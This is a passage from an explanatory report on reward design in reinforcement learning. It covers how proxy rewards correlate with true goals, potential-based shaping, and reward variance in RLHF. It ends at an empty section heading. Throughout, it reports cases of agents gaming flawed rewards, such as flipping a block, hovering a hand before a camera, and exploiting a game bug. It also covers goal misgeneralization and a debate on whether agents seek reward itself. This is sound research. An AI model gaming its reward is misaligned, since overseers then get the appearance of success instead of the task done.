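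A reward for speed has the same flaw, since the agent earns more by rocking in the valley until the time limit than by leaving the valley. The flaw disappears if the designers keep the −1 and add the speed to it. The car's speed never exceeds 0.07, so each step of delay adds at most 0.07 and subtracts 1. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) also keeps the −1, but adds height as a *shaping potential*. The agent gains reward for climbing and loses it again for rolling back, so waiting near the top earns nothing extra.

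Gymnasium's continuous version of the task, in which the agent also chooses how hard to accelerate, uses a different proxy. According to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* page, each step subtracts 0.1 times the square of the action, reaching the flag adds 100, and an episode lasts at most 999 steps. Without discounting, a car that reaches the flag in 100 steps gets the same return as one that takes 900, if their total action penalties are equal. The proxy therefore suits designers who want to save effort better than those who want a quick arrival.

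It also gives a passive agent some credit. If actions are uniformly random between −1 and 1 and the car never reaches the flag, the average return is about −33. An agent that never accelerates has a return of 0. If the best score is taken to be 90, the leader-board mark, this agent's fit is 0.27, even though it has done nothing to reach the flag. Oller and colleagues found that the vast majority of their random networks were caught in a large local optimum in this task. Their best network scored 96.1, a fit of 1.05, so 90 is not the real maximum.

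### Simulated runners

Much research on learned movement uses simulated bodies that have to move forward, such as the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. Its usual reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. This proxy is close to the goal if the designers only want the half-cheetah to travel fast, but it leaves out whether it runs on its feet. The task's rules don't require that either, since, as *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) notes, nothing the half-cheetah does ends the episode early.

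The same paper also uses the ant, a four-legged body in three dimensions. The researchers removed the reward terms for effort, contact and staying healthy, so that the reward depended only on forward displacement. But they kept a rule that ended the episode once the ant had been upside down for one second. Such a rule can exclude behaviour that the reward does not penalise.

A small example shows how the missing rule can affect the correlation. Suppose the proxy return is the distance a runner covers and the true return is the distance it covers on its feet. In four episodes, the runner stays upright and covers 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres. In a fifth, it slides 3 metres on its back, so its true return is 0. The correlation over the five episodes is 0.92. If it slides 10 metres instead, the correlation is exactly 0. A batch with only slow slides would make the proxy seem good, and training would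 then favour any fast slide the agent discovered.

*Habitats* (2026), a framework that generates new objectives for agents, shows that a reward may need several terms to specify one movement. To make a simulated cheetah crawl fast, the reward combined forward speed with a steep penalty for raising the torso. It also needed a penalty on orientation to suppress tumbling and flipping, and a small penalty on the size of the actions to discourage rapid joint vibration. Another reward made the same cheetah hop on the spot by rewarding upward velocity and heavily penalising horizontal movement. The hopping agent did well on its own proxy, but its fit to a reward for forward speed would be close to 0.

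Other odd gaits violate goals that are less obvious than staying upright. The walker that hooked its legs together covered distance, but its gait was useless to anyone who wanted a robot to walk. *S-Cheetah* (2026) describes a four-legged robot whose movable spine is meant to help drive it forward. *S-Cheetah* argues that rewards for holding a target speed and saving power, which earlier work relied on, are highly susceptible to reward hacking because the policy tends to reach the target speed with minimal or irregular spine movements. A designer who cares only about speed would not consider this a failure. The team added separate rewards for spine movement and for the order in which the feet land, so the proxy specifies more about how the robot should run.

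A speed target can also unintentionally favour one gait. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) explains that trotting keeps a robot's body at a nearly constant speed, so a reward for matching a set speed strongly favours a trot. Animals rarely walk this way, because it takes additional effort. When the researchers rewarded the robot for reaching a position instead, it took larger and smoother steps, but it learned to walk in only one direction relative to its body, turning round instead of walking sideways or backwards. This direction varied at random between training runs. Walking in only one direction is a problem if the robot has to go back and forth repeatedly, and a test with one-way routes would probably not reveal it.

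In *Learning Symmetric and Low-energy Locomotion* (2018), a simulated four-legged character with a high target speed learned to trot in some runs and gallop in others under the same reward, depending on the random seed of its initial policy. If both gaits hold the target speed equally well and incur the same penalties, they have the same fit, but a designer who wanted a gallop would be satisfied only with the runs that produced one.

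### A flipped block and a badly placed camera

In the block-stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the true objective is for a red block to rest on top of a blue one. The proxy is the height of the red block's bottom face while the robot is not touching the block. Stacking the block and turning it upside down on the table both raise that face by about one block's height, so the proxy gives them nearly the same reward, but flipping is much easier.

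Suppose the proxy return is 1 if the block's bottom face ends up high and 0 otherwise, and the true return is 1 only for a stack. An untrained arm that never moves the block gets 0 on both, so the correlation is undefined. If 100 episodes later in training contain 10 stacks, 10 flips and 80 failures, the correlation is 0.67. With 1 stack and 19 flips instead, it falls to 0.20, even though the total proxy return is the same. Once the agent flips the block every time, the proxy return is always 1 and the true return is always 0, so the correlation is undefined again.

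People who try to stack the block either succeed or drop it, so the correlation over their attempts would be 1. Human demonstrations would therefore not have revealed the conditions that the reward left out, which Krakovna and colleagues list: the block's top face has to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face has to line up with the top of the blue block.

The grasping robot that hovered in front of the camera also had a high fit, in this case to the evaluators' judgement, but it didn't move the object. While the hand is still clumsy, an image that looks like a grasp probably shows one, so the correlation between the evaluators' judgement and actual grasping is likely to be high early in training.

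Krakovna and colleagues note that additional feedback can correct a reward model that predicts the evaluators' judgement badly, but here the judgement itself was wrong. Evaluators who saw more pictures from the same angle could have made the same mistake. A second camera at the side would have shown the gap between the hand and the object.

### The correlation before, during and after training

The correlation depends on which stage of training the episodes come from. The table compares the cases. The true return is measured within the time limit, and "fully trained" means a perfect fit to the proxy.

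| Task and proxy | True objective | Untrained agent | Partly trained agent | Fully trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, +1 per step | Time upright | 1 | 1 | Undefined |
| Mountain car, −1 per step | Early arrival | Undefined | 1 | 1 |
| Mountain car, height at every step | Early arrival | Undefined | −1 or 0.38 in the examples | Undefined |
| Runner, distance covered | Distance on its feet | 1 if it never flips | 0.92 or 0 in the examples | Undefined if it always slides on its back |
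| Block, height of bottom face | Red block on blue | Undefined | 0.67 or 0.20 in the examples | Undefined if it always flips the block |

A perfect cart-pole agent and a robot that always flips its block both have an undefined correlation, even though only the cart-pole agent has reached its goal. Sampling an early and a late copy of the agent, as *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* did, would not expose the fault in the block reward, because neither copy's returns vary. The designers would need episodes from the middle of training, when the robot still sometimes stacks the block and sometimes flips it.

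## What decides how closely an agent fits its proxy, and does a closer fit help?

A robot that flips its block every time fits its proxy perfectly, because training found a behaviour the proxy rewards and made it reliable. Training often produces a much looser fit. In mountain car, some learners collected almost none of the available return, even though the reward matched the goal nearly perfectly.

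### What holds the fit down

A common obstacle to a close fit is a reward that rarely changes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, uses Laud and DeJong's 2003 definition of the *reward horizon* as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When the horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task, not the whole task. The cart-pole reward that only penalises falling has a long horizon because, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain, all other states look the same until the penalty has propagated back through the agent's value estimates. Poor exploration makes this worse because the agent may never reach an informative reward.

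An agent's limits also affect how closely it fits its proxy. Some learners count rewards only a fixed number of steps ahead. If a mountain car counted only ten steps, its return would be −10 whichever way it drove, unless it could reach the flag within those steps, so it would have no reason to back up the opposite slope. Limited capacity can also prevent a close fit. For example, a cart-pole policy that uses only the pole's angle stays crude however long it trains.

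The optimiser also matters, because algorithms use the same reward differently. *Best-of-N sampling* draws N answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it uses only the order of the rewards. Policy gradient methods shift probability towards actions in proportion to how far their returns exceed the average, so they also use the size of the differences between rewards.

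### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Designers often deal with a sparse reward by adding smaller rewards for progress, which is called *shaping*. Careless shaping changes which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

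Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in front of a goal. Reaching the goal adds 100 to the reward, and every other move subtracts 1. If the designers add 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back give a net reward of 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats those two moves forever earns more than one that reaches the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designers assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$

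$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, these additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because step 0 contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, step 1 contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the terms for each later state before the last cancel in the same way. If the final state has a potential of 0, the shaped return is $G - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 to the reward for a move forward and subtract 3 from the reward for a move back. A move forward and a move back then give a total reward of −2, as they did before shaping.

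Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it by a positive factor, may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designers know more about the task. Time limits also need care, because if one ends an episode in a state with a high potential, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ stays in the return, and the agent gains by being in such a state when time runs out.

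Shaping of this kind does not change a policy's fit, because the fit is a ratio of differences between expected returns, and shaping shifts every expected return by the same constant, which cancels. It can change the correlation with the goal if episodes start in different states, because $\Phi(s_0)$ then varies between episodes. Suppose the proxy return originally equals the true return, and $\Phi(s_0)$ has the same variance as that return and is independent of it. Shaping then lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.71, even though the ranking of policies is unchanged.

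### What shaping does not promise

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how quickly the agent finds it. The ideal potential is the highest expected return attainable from each state. With that potential, the expected shaped reward is 0 for the best action in every state and negative for any worse action, so an agent that looks only one step ahead can choose correctly. But designers who knew these values would have little need to train an agent, so in practice they guess. In one test, Ng and colleagues used a grid in which each move gives a reward of −1 and works about 80% of the time. They set the potential to the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

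*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad guess can slow learning without limit, because it can steer exploration away from the useful parts of the task. The paper proposes using a language model's feedback as the potential, but its pilot experiment ran without shaping, so it doesn't show whether such a potential speeds up or slows down learning.

Even a sensible potential can discourage progress early in training. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and a step of progress raises the potential from 10 to 10.05. The shaping reward is $0.99 \times 10.05 - 10$, or about −0.05. If the agent's value estimates start at zero, it will rate the step below actions it has never tried. Subtracting 10 from every potential raises the reward to about +0.05 without changing which states the designers prefer. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement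 Learning* (2025) derives how such a shift can make shaping more effective, and tests the method on grid worlds, cart-pole and mountain car.

The benefit also depends on the algorithm. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a value-learning agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. Shaping therefore works like a better or worse first guess. According to *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023), shaping does not change the expected update in policy gradient methods and can make individual updates noisier. The expected update stays the same because the shaping terms telescope, adding $-\Phi(s_t)$ to the return from state $s_t$ onwards whichever action the agent takes, so on average they do not favour one action over another.

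### Rewards that suit the learner's current policy

A designer who wants faster learning could choose the reward for that purpose. Devidze and colleagues define the informativeness of a candidate reward $R$ as how well the learner would do on the original reward after one update with $R$. In this report's terms, their measure concerns how quickly the fit can improve, not correlation with the goal.

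Computing the score requires an actual update, so they derive an approximation from one step of policy gradient. Let $\pi$ be the learner's current policy and $\pi^T$ a *target policy*, which is optimal or nearly so. Let $d^{\pi}(s)$ and $d^{T}(s)$ be how often each policy visits state $s$, and let $A^T(s,a)$ be the advantage of an action if the target policy takes over afterwards. For a learner that looks only at immediate reward, the criterion is

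$$I(R)=\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,d^{T}(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)^2\big[A^{T}(s,a)-\bar A^{T}(s)\big]\big[R(s,a)-\bar R(s)\big],$$

where the bars denote averages over the learner's own actions in that state. Apart from the squared probability, the inner sum is a covariance between how good each action is and how much the reward pays for it. Unlike a correlation, a covariance grows with the spread of the rewards, so a reward scores well if it favours the right actions and also separates them clearly from the wrong ones.

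The formula includes the learner's policy because the learner cannot learn from a reward for something it never does. Consider a single state with a good action (advantage 0, reward 1) and a bad action (advantage −1, reward 0). If the learner picks the good action half the time, $I$ is 0.125. If it picks the good action only 10% of the time, $I$ falls to 0.016. The value is the same at 90%, when the learner has little left to learn. The best reward to offer therefore changes during training.

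In the method of Devidze and colleagues, a teacher picks the reward with the highest $I$ from a permitted set, the learner trains on it, and the teacher picks again. One restriction on the set ensures that any policy optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the original. Another keeps the reward simple enough to interpret, for example by giving whole blocks of a grid the same value. They prove that, in a simplified case without these restrictions, the learner reaches an optimal policy after a number of rounds that grows with the number of actions but not with the number of states.

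They ran experiments on two small navigation tasks. In one, the agent crosses a grid of four rooms to a goal worth 10, and in the other it must pick up a key before going to the goal. The tasks give no other reward, reset after 30 steps, and sometimes replace the agent's action with a random one. They always measured performance on the original reward, averaging over 40 runs on the first task and 30 on the second. Agents learned significantly faster with the adaptive rewards than with the original reward, a reward that only met the restrictions, or an earlier design that ignores the learner's policy. The advantage was larger for a group of five learners with different bad habits, such as often taking a wrong action in doorways.

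The main limitation is that the method assumes the teacher already has a near-optimal policy. That is reasonable if the learner is a student playing an educational game, one of the paper's intended uses, but not if nobody knows how to do the task. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), a thesis that includes this work, also develops a method without a teacher, in which the agent designs its own rewards during training and gets an exploration bonus. According to the paper itself, changing the reward during training could make learning unstable.

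### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Direction and spread both matter for language models too. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers train a language model to give answers that a reward model scores highly. They usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy leaves out *reward variance*, or how far apart the reward model scores the answers the language model is likely to give.

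Suppose a reward model gives gibberish a score of 0 and fluent answers between 0.98 and 1, all in the right order. Its accuracy is perfect. But if the language model writes only fluent answers, all its scores are nearly the same, and a policy gradient method has almost nothing to work with. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

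$$\big(\text{average reward variance under the initial policy}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

All else equal, a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly while an almost completely inaccurate one raises it fast, and that the better of two reward models can depend on the initial policy. Both proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for every possible answer.

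They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used an existing reward model called ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from a public dataset. A sixth proxy kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the differences between scores. On a common scale, the compressed proxy had an accuracy of 1 and a variance of 0.111, compared with a variance of 0.256 for ArmoRM itself. The proxy trained only on Pythia's own answers had an accuracy of 0.660 on such answers and a variance of 0.630.

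Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies. During the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. The glider likewise learned better from a proxy than from the height it had gained. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each property of a reward and the gains after one pass.

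| Property | Gain in the reward used for training | Gain in the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Accuracy on answers from the dataset | −0.933 | −0.507 |
| Accuracy on both | −0.870 | −0.397 |
| Average of variance and accuracy on both | 0.676 | 0.940 |

These coefficients come from only a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers deliberately flattened. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy is not always negatively correlated with the gain. The comparison between the first and last rows is more useful. Variance alone almost perfectly predicts how much proxy reward the agent collects, but the best prediction of how much the true reward rises requires both variance and accuracy.

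A second experiment used publicly available reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model tested and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, so an engineer who compared only the proxy reward curves would have picked it. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

Longer training on a proxy can also undo earlier progress. Razin and colleagues found that the true reward levelled off sooner than with ArmoRM and could then fall, and in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* more capable agents sometimes ended up with a lower true reward. Developers therefore limit the fit by training for only a few passes and subtracting a penalty from the reward when the language model's answers become too different from those it gave before training. *Reward Function Design* uses the term *over-sculpting* for training that makes an agent's motivations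 match the reward so closely that the agent exploits the reward's errors. It says that stopping early probably won't solve this, because an agent whose training stops too soon may have learned to pursue something else.

### A coin at the end of the level

Agents trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game, learned to pursue something other than the reward. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

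This is goal misgeneralization, which Langosco and colleagues define as an agent getting a low reward in a changed environment while still acting capably and appearing to optimise a different reward. It differs from reward hacking, where the agent scores well on a flawed reward, because the reward here is correct and the agent scores badly on it.

An agent that ignores the coin still often runs into it. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent that did not seek the coin got it in 55.50%. On a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is getting every coin, the trained agent scores only 0.08. Setting 0 at the result of a random player would hide how little the agent improves on the baseline, because a random player would presumably die long before reaching most coins.

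Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. An agent that ignores the coin would still collect about 99.1% of all the coins in training if it got the coin by accident in 55.5% of the altered levels and never failed otherwise. The two goals therefore differ in fit by less than one percentage point in training, but by more than 40 points in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result, in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level found coins anywhere in the level.

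Looking inside the agent does not give a simple answer about its goal either, because its critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the level, while its policy had learned to move right. The critic, which estimates future reward, rated states at the end of the level much higher than others, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases in which it reached it, even though the critic gave its highest values to states just before the wall.

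In another of their experiments, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training did not determine whether the goal was colour or shape, so even an agent that fit its proxy perfectly could have chosen either one.

### Does the agent pursue reward at all?

The CoinRun agent did not pursue the coin. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues, mainly for policy gradient methods, that we shouldn't expect a more capable agent to pursue the reward itself either. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. According to Turner, training doesn't normally produce such an agent because reward only strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action.

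In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward an AI for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the AI's tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and throw it away. If the AI later works out that the button causes these changes, it still has no reason to press it, because thoughts about pressing the button have never led to a reward. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it would weaken its tendency to clean up.

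Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal is always the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects just as much as agents that seek reward. Evolution likewise selected humans for reproductive success without making it their main aim. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the reward-maximising policy, but Turner thinks their conditions fail in practice because they require far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

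Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered in the comments that a policy of choosing whatever should lead to reward will tend to outperform one of trying to complete the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking policy. He argues that incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition. He also finds the comparison with humans weak, because much more than reward learning seems to shape what people want.

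Lukas Finnveden argued more specifically that when people rate an AI's answers, it can almost always do slightly better by working out what the raters will like than by simply doing the task. These small differences would keep pushing it towards the reward. Steven Byrnes took a position in between. An agent might come to want the task, the reward or both, and a sufficiently self-aware agent that wants the task could avoid situations that would change what it wants. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of the many people who refuse an addictive drug because they expect it to be rewarding and don't want to become addicted. Byrnes therefore claims only that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

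Others questioned how new the argument was. Richard Ngo thought Turner had stated it far too strongly and that fewer researchers had made the mistake than Turner believed. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on trained systems that pursue goals of their own, already contained the basic point, according to one of its co-authors.

Most of the commenters accept Turner's claim that a high return does not show what an agent is pursuing, and CoinRun supports it. CoinRun can't settle the rest of Turner's argument, because the coin and the reward still coincide in the levels where the coin is placed randomly. An agent that goes for the coin there could be pursuing either the coin or the reward. Distinguishing the two would require levels in which some coins give no reward, and an agent that can find out which ones.

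The disagreement is about what the last few percentage points of fit indicate. If Christiano and Finnveden are right, an agent that gains those points on a proxy with small errors has probably learned to exploit the errors, so designers should treat a nearly perfect fit as a warning. If Turner is right, an agent can fit the proxy almost perfectly and still pursue the task, provided that training never reinforced the exploits.

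## Does a high correlation survive when the proxy is optimised?

A high correlation often doesn't last once a policy is trained on the proxy. The correlation is measured over a set of episodes, and training changes which episodes the policy produces. The correlation between the two rewards' returns can therefore drop from nearly 1 to nearly −1 even though neither reward has changed.

### Eight episodes

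Suppose designers run an untrained agent for five episodes, train it on the proxy, and run it for three more.

| Episodes | Proxy returns | True returns | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 | 0.96 |
| After training | 8, 9, 10 | 4, 2, 1 | −0.98 |
| All eight | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 4, 2, 1 | 0.05 |

Each correlation is accurate for the episodes it was computed from. The pooled value is the least useful, because no single agent behaves like the mixture and because it would change if the designers ran more episodes of either agent.

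The regression decomposition shows where the prediction fails. Over the five early episodes, the best line is $T = -0.2 + P$, which has a slope of 1. Training raises the mean proxy return from 3 to 9, so the line predicts a gain of 6 in the true return. In fact the mean true return falls from 2.8 to 2.33, and the residual accounts for the difference:

$$\Delta\bar{T} = 1\times 6 - 6.47 = -0.47.$$

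Before training, the residual had a standard deviation of 0.4, so its mean has moved by 16 standard deviations. The early episodes did not reveal this shift because none had a proxy return above 5. Their correlation of 0.96 was compatible with any true returns at proxy returns of 8, 9 and 10.

The harm also depends on how far training goes. The trained agent's episode with a proxy return of 8 has a true return of 4, well above the early average. An agent that reliably produced such episodes would have been an improvement.

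### What training does to the sample

Training produces behaviour that the reference policy never showed. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that a correlation defined under a reference policy lets the two rewards diverge arbitrarily where that policy never goes, so the true reward there can be arbitrarily bad for any given correlation. Keeping the agent close to the reference policy can limit the damage, and *Correlated Proxies* derives a bound of this kind.

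Training also narrows the range of proxy returns, which can lower the correlation without harming the true return. Suppose the two returns are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. The correlation is only 0.48 among the 10% of episodes with the highest proxy returns, and 0.38 among the top 1%. But the mean true return is 1.4 standard deviations above average in the top 10% and 2.1 in the top 1%, so selecting harder on the proxy still helps. The regression slope distinguishes this case from the eight episodes. Selecting on the proxy doesn't change the slope when the returns are jointly normal, whereas in the eight episodes the slope falls from 1 before training to −1.5 after.

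Rare, large errors can do more harm under optimisation than their effect on the correlation suggests. Suppose the true return is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy equals the true return except in one episode in a thousand, where a fault adds 10 points. The correlation is 0.95. If the designers run 100 episodes and keep the one with the highest proxy return, its expected true return is about 2.3. If they run 1,000, the expected true return drops to about 1.4, because there is a 63% chance that at least one episode has a fault, and a faulty episode will almost always have the highest proxy return.

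*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats this more generally by comparing the tails of the proxy's error and the goal, that is, how common extreme values are in each. As the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, the correlation under strong selection falls towards zero and further optimisation becomes useless. If the error's tail is heavier still, the correlation turns negative and optimisation does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also cites earlier work in which Goodhart's law holds or fails depending on the relative thickness of the two tails. An ordinary correlation is a poor guide to the tails because extreme episodes are rare in the sample.

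### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic test of what happens when agents optimise flawed proxies. They used four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars among human drivers, setting social distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote nine proxies with three kinds of flaw. A proxy with a *misweighting* flaw includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. One with an *ontological* flaw uses a different quantity to capture the goal, such as average speed instead of commute time. One with a *scope* flaw measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

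| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward drop? | Was there an abrupt shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
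| COVID | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies. One of the four misweighted proxies caused a drop, compared with four of the other five, but nine cases are too few to establish a pattern. The researchers designed these proxies to be faulty, so the results do not show how often proxies fail in general.

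One experiment tested whether only poorly correlated proxies lead to hacking. It compared early and trained copies of each agent, measuring the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes. The trained copies had lower correlations, but these were still high, even for some agents that hacked their reward. Only the traffic proxy that replaced commute time with speed had a negative correlation.

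A positive correlation can occur alongside reward hacking because each correlation is calculated from the episodes of a single agent with a fixed policy. The returns differ between episodes because of traffic, starting positions and chance. For example, suppose a small agent drives on days with heavy, normal and light traffic and gets 4, 5 and 6 on both the proxy and the true objective. On the same days, a larger agent gets 7, 8 and 9 on the proxy but 2, 3 and 4 on the true objective. Each agent has a correlation of 1, since lighter traffic raises both returns for both agents. Yet switching to the larger agent lowers the mean true return from 5 to 3, and the correlation over all six episodes is −0.38.

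The correlations were still of some use. Highly correlated pairs of rewards showed no hacking and negatively correlated pairs showed the most, so a designer could have rejected a proxy with a negative correlation. Moderately positive correlations were harder to interpret, particularly since each was calculated from only 30 episodes.

### Abrupt changes in behaviour

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks typically earned more proxy reward and less true reward. For four proxies, agents with networks above a certain size behaved differently, and their true reward fell sharply. The researchers call this sudden change a *phase transition*.

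In the traffic task with the speed proxy, small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slightly slowed the traffic already there. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised average speed, because the cars on the motorway far outnumbered those waiting, but it also raised average commute time. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. But it also meant strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, and the proxy did not account for the political damage.

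The insulin task changed gradually. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit offsets the cost of about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, so it was worse for a patient mainly concerned about the bill.

Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. When the proxy in Riverraid rewarded survival and penalised shooting, larger networks shot less but survived longer, and they earned more game points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock ran on.

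A more capable agent can also earn less true reward without earning more proxy reward. When the researchers let the self-driving cars adjust their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect. In both cases, a designer who monitored only the proxy would have missed the decline.

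Longer training had a similar effect on the Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement. The proxy and true reward rose together at first, and then the true reward fell. This proxy appears to be one of the four listed as harmless in the table, so a proxy that seems harmless when network size increases may still cause harm when training is longer.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful agents by comparing their actions with those of an agent people had already judged acceptable. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

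### How often the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues generated rewards at random instead of picking proxies by hand. Their 2024 conference paper *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, summarised in an essay of the same name, used environments small enough to solve by computer: grids, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip off, branching trees, and environments with random transitions. For each environment, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to get ten proxies, some close to the true reward and others far from it.

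They varied how strongly the agent optimised the proxy, from choosing actions at random to following the best policy for the proxy. To measure the damage, they rescaled the true return so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1, then subtracted the final score from the highest score along the way. The difference is above zero whenever the agent would have scored higher by optimising the proxy less.

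In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, fully optimising the proxy gave a lower true return than one of the weaker levels of optimisation tested. That percentage depends on the mix of proxies and includes even tiny drops. In a separate set of experiments with random transitions, the drop tended to be larger for proxies further from the true reward, but the distance explained only 8% of the variation. With closer proxies, the true return also tended to peak later. Agents that gave more weight to rewards further in the future had slightly larger drops, while the number of states made no significant difference.

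### The angle between two rewards

Karwowski and colleagues explain these drops geometrically. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of each coordinate times the reward for that action in that state. Each reward function is therefore an arrow, and the return grows as the point moves in the arrow's direction. The attainable points form a solid with flat faces, because an agent can't take every action all the time.

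A robot with two chores shows how the boundary causes trouble. It can usefully vacuum for one hour a day and polish the floor for up to three. The proxy gives 1 point per hour of either chore. The true value is 1 per hour of vacuuming and −0.2 per hour of polishing, which wears down the floor.

Training starts with an idle robot and increases the time spent on both chores equally, since the proxy rewards them equally. When the robot does one hour of each, the proxy return is 2 and the true return is 0.8. Vacuuming has reached its limit, so the robot can raise the proxy return only by polishing more. At three hours of polishing, the proxy return is 4, but the true return has fallen to 0.4.

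In this example the arrows for the proxy and the true reward are 56° apart. If they had been less than 45° apart, polishing would have had a positive true value and the true return would have kept rising. More generally, optimising any proxy less than 90° from the true reward improves the true return as long as the agent is free to move straight along the proxy's arrow. The true return can start to fall when a limit forces the agent to change direction. Stronger optimisation is riskier because the agent meets more limits, each of which can make the true return start falling, and the changes of direction take it further from the proxy's arrow.

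### Stopping early, and what it costs

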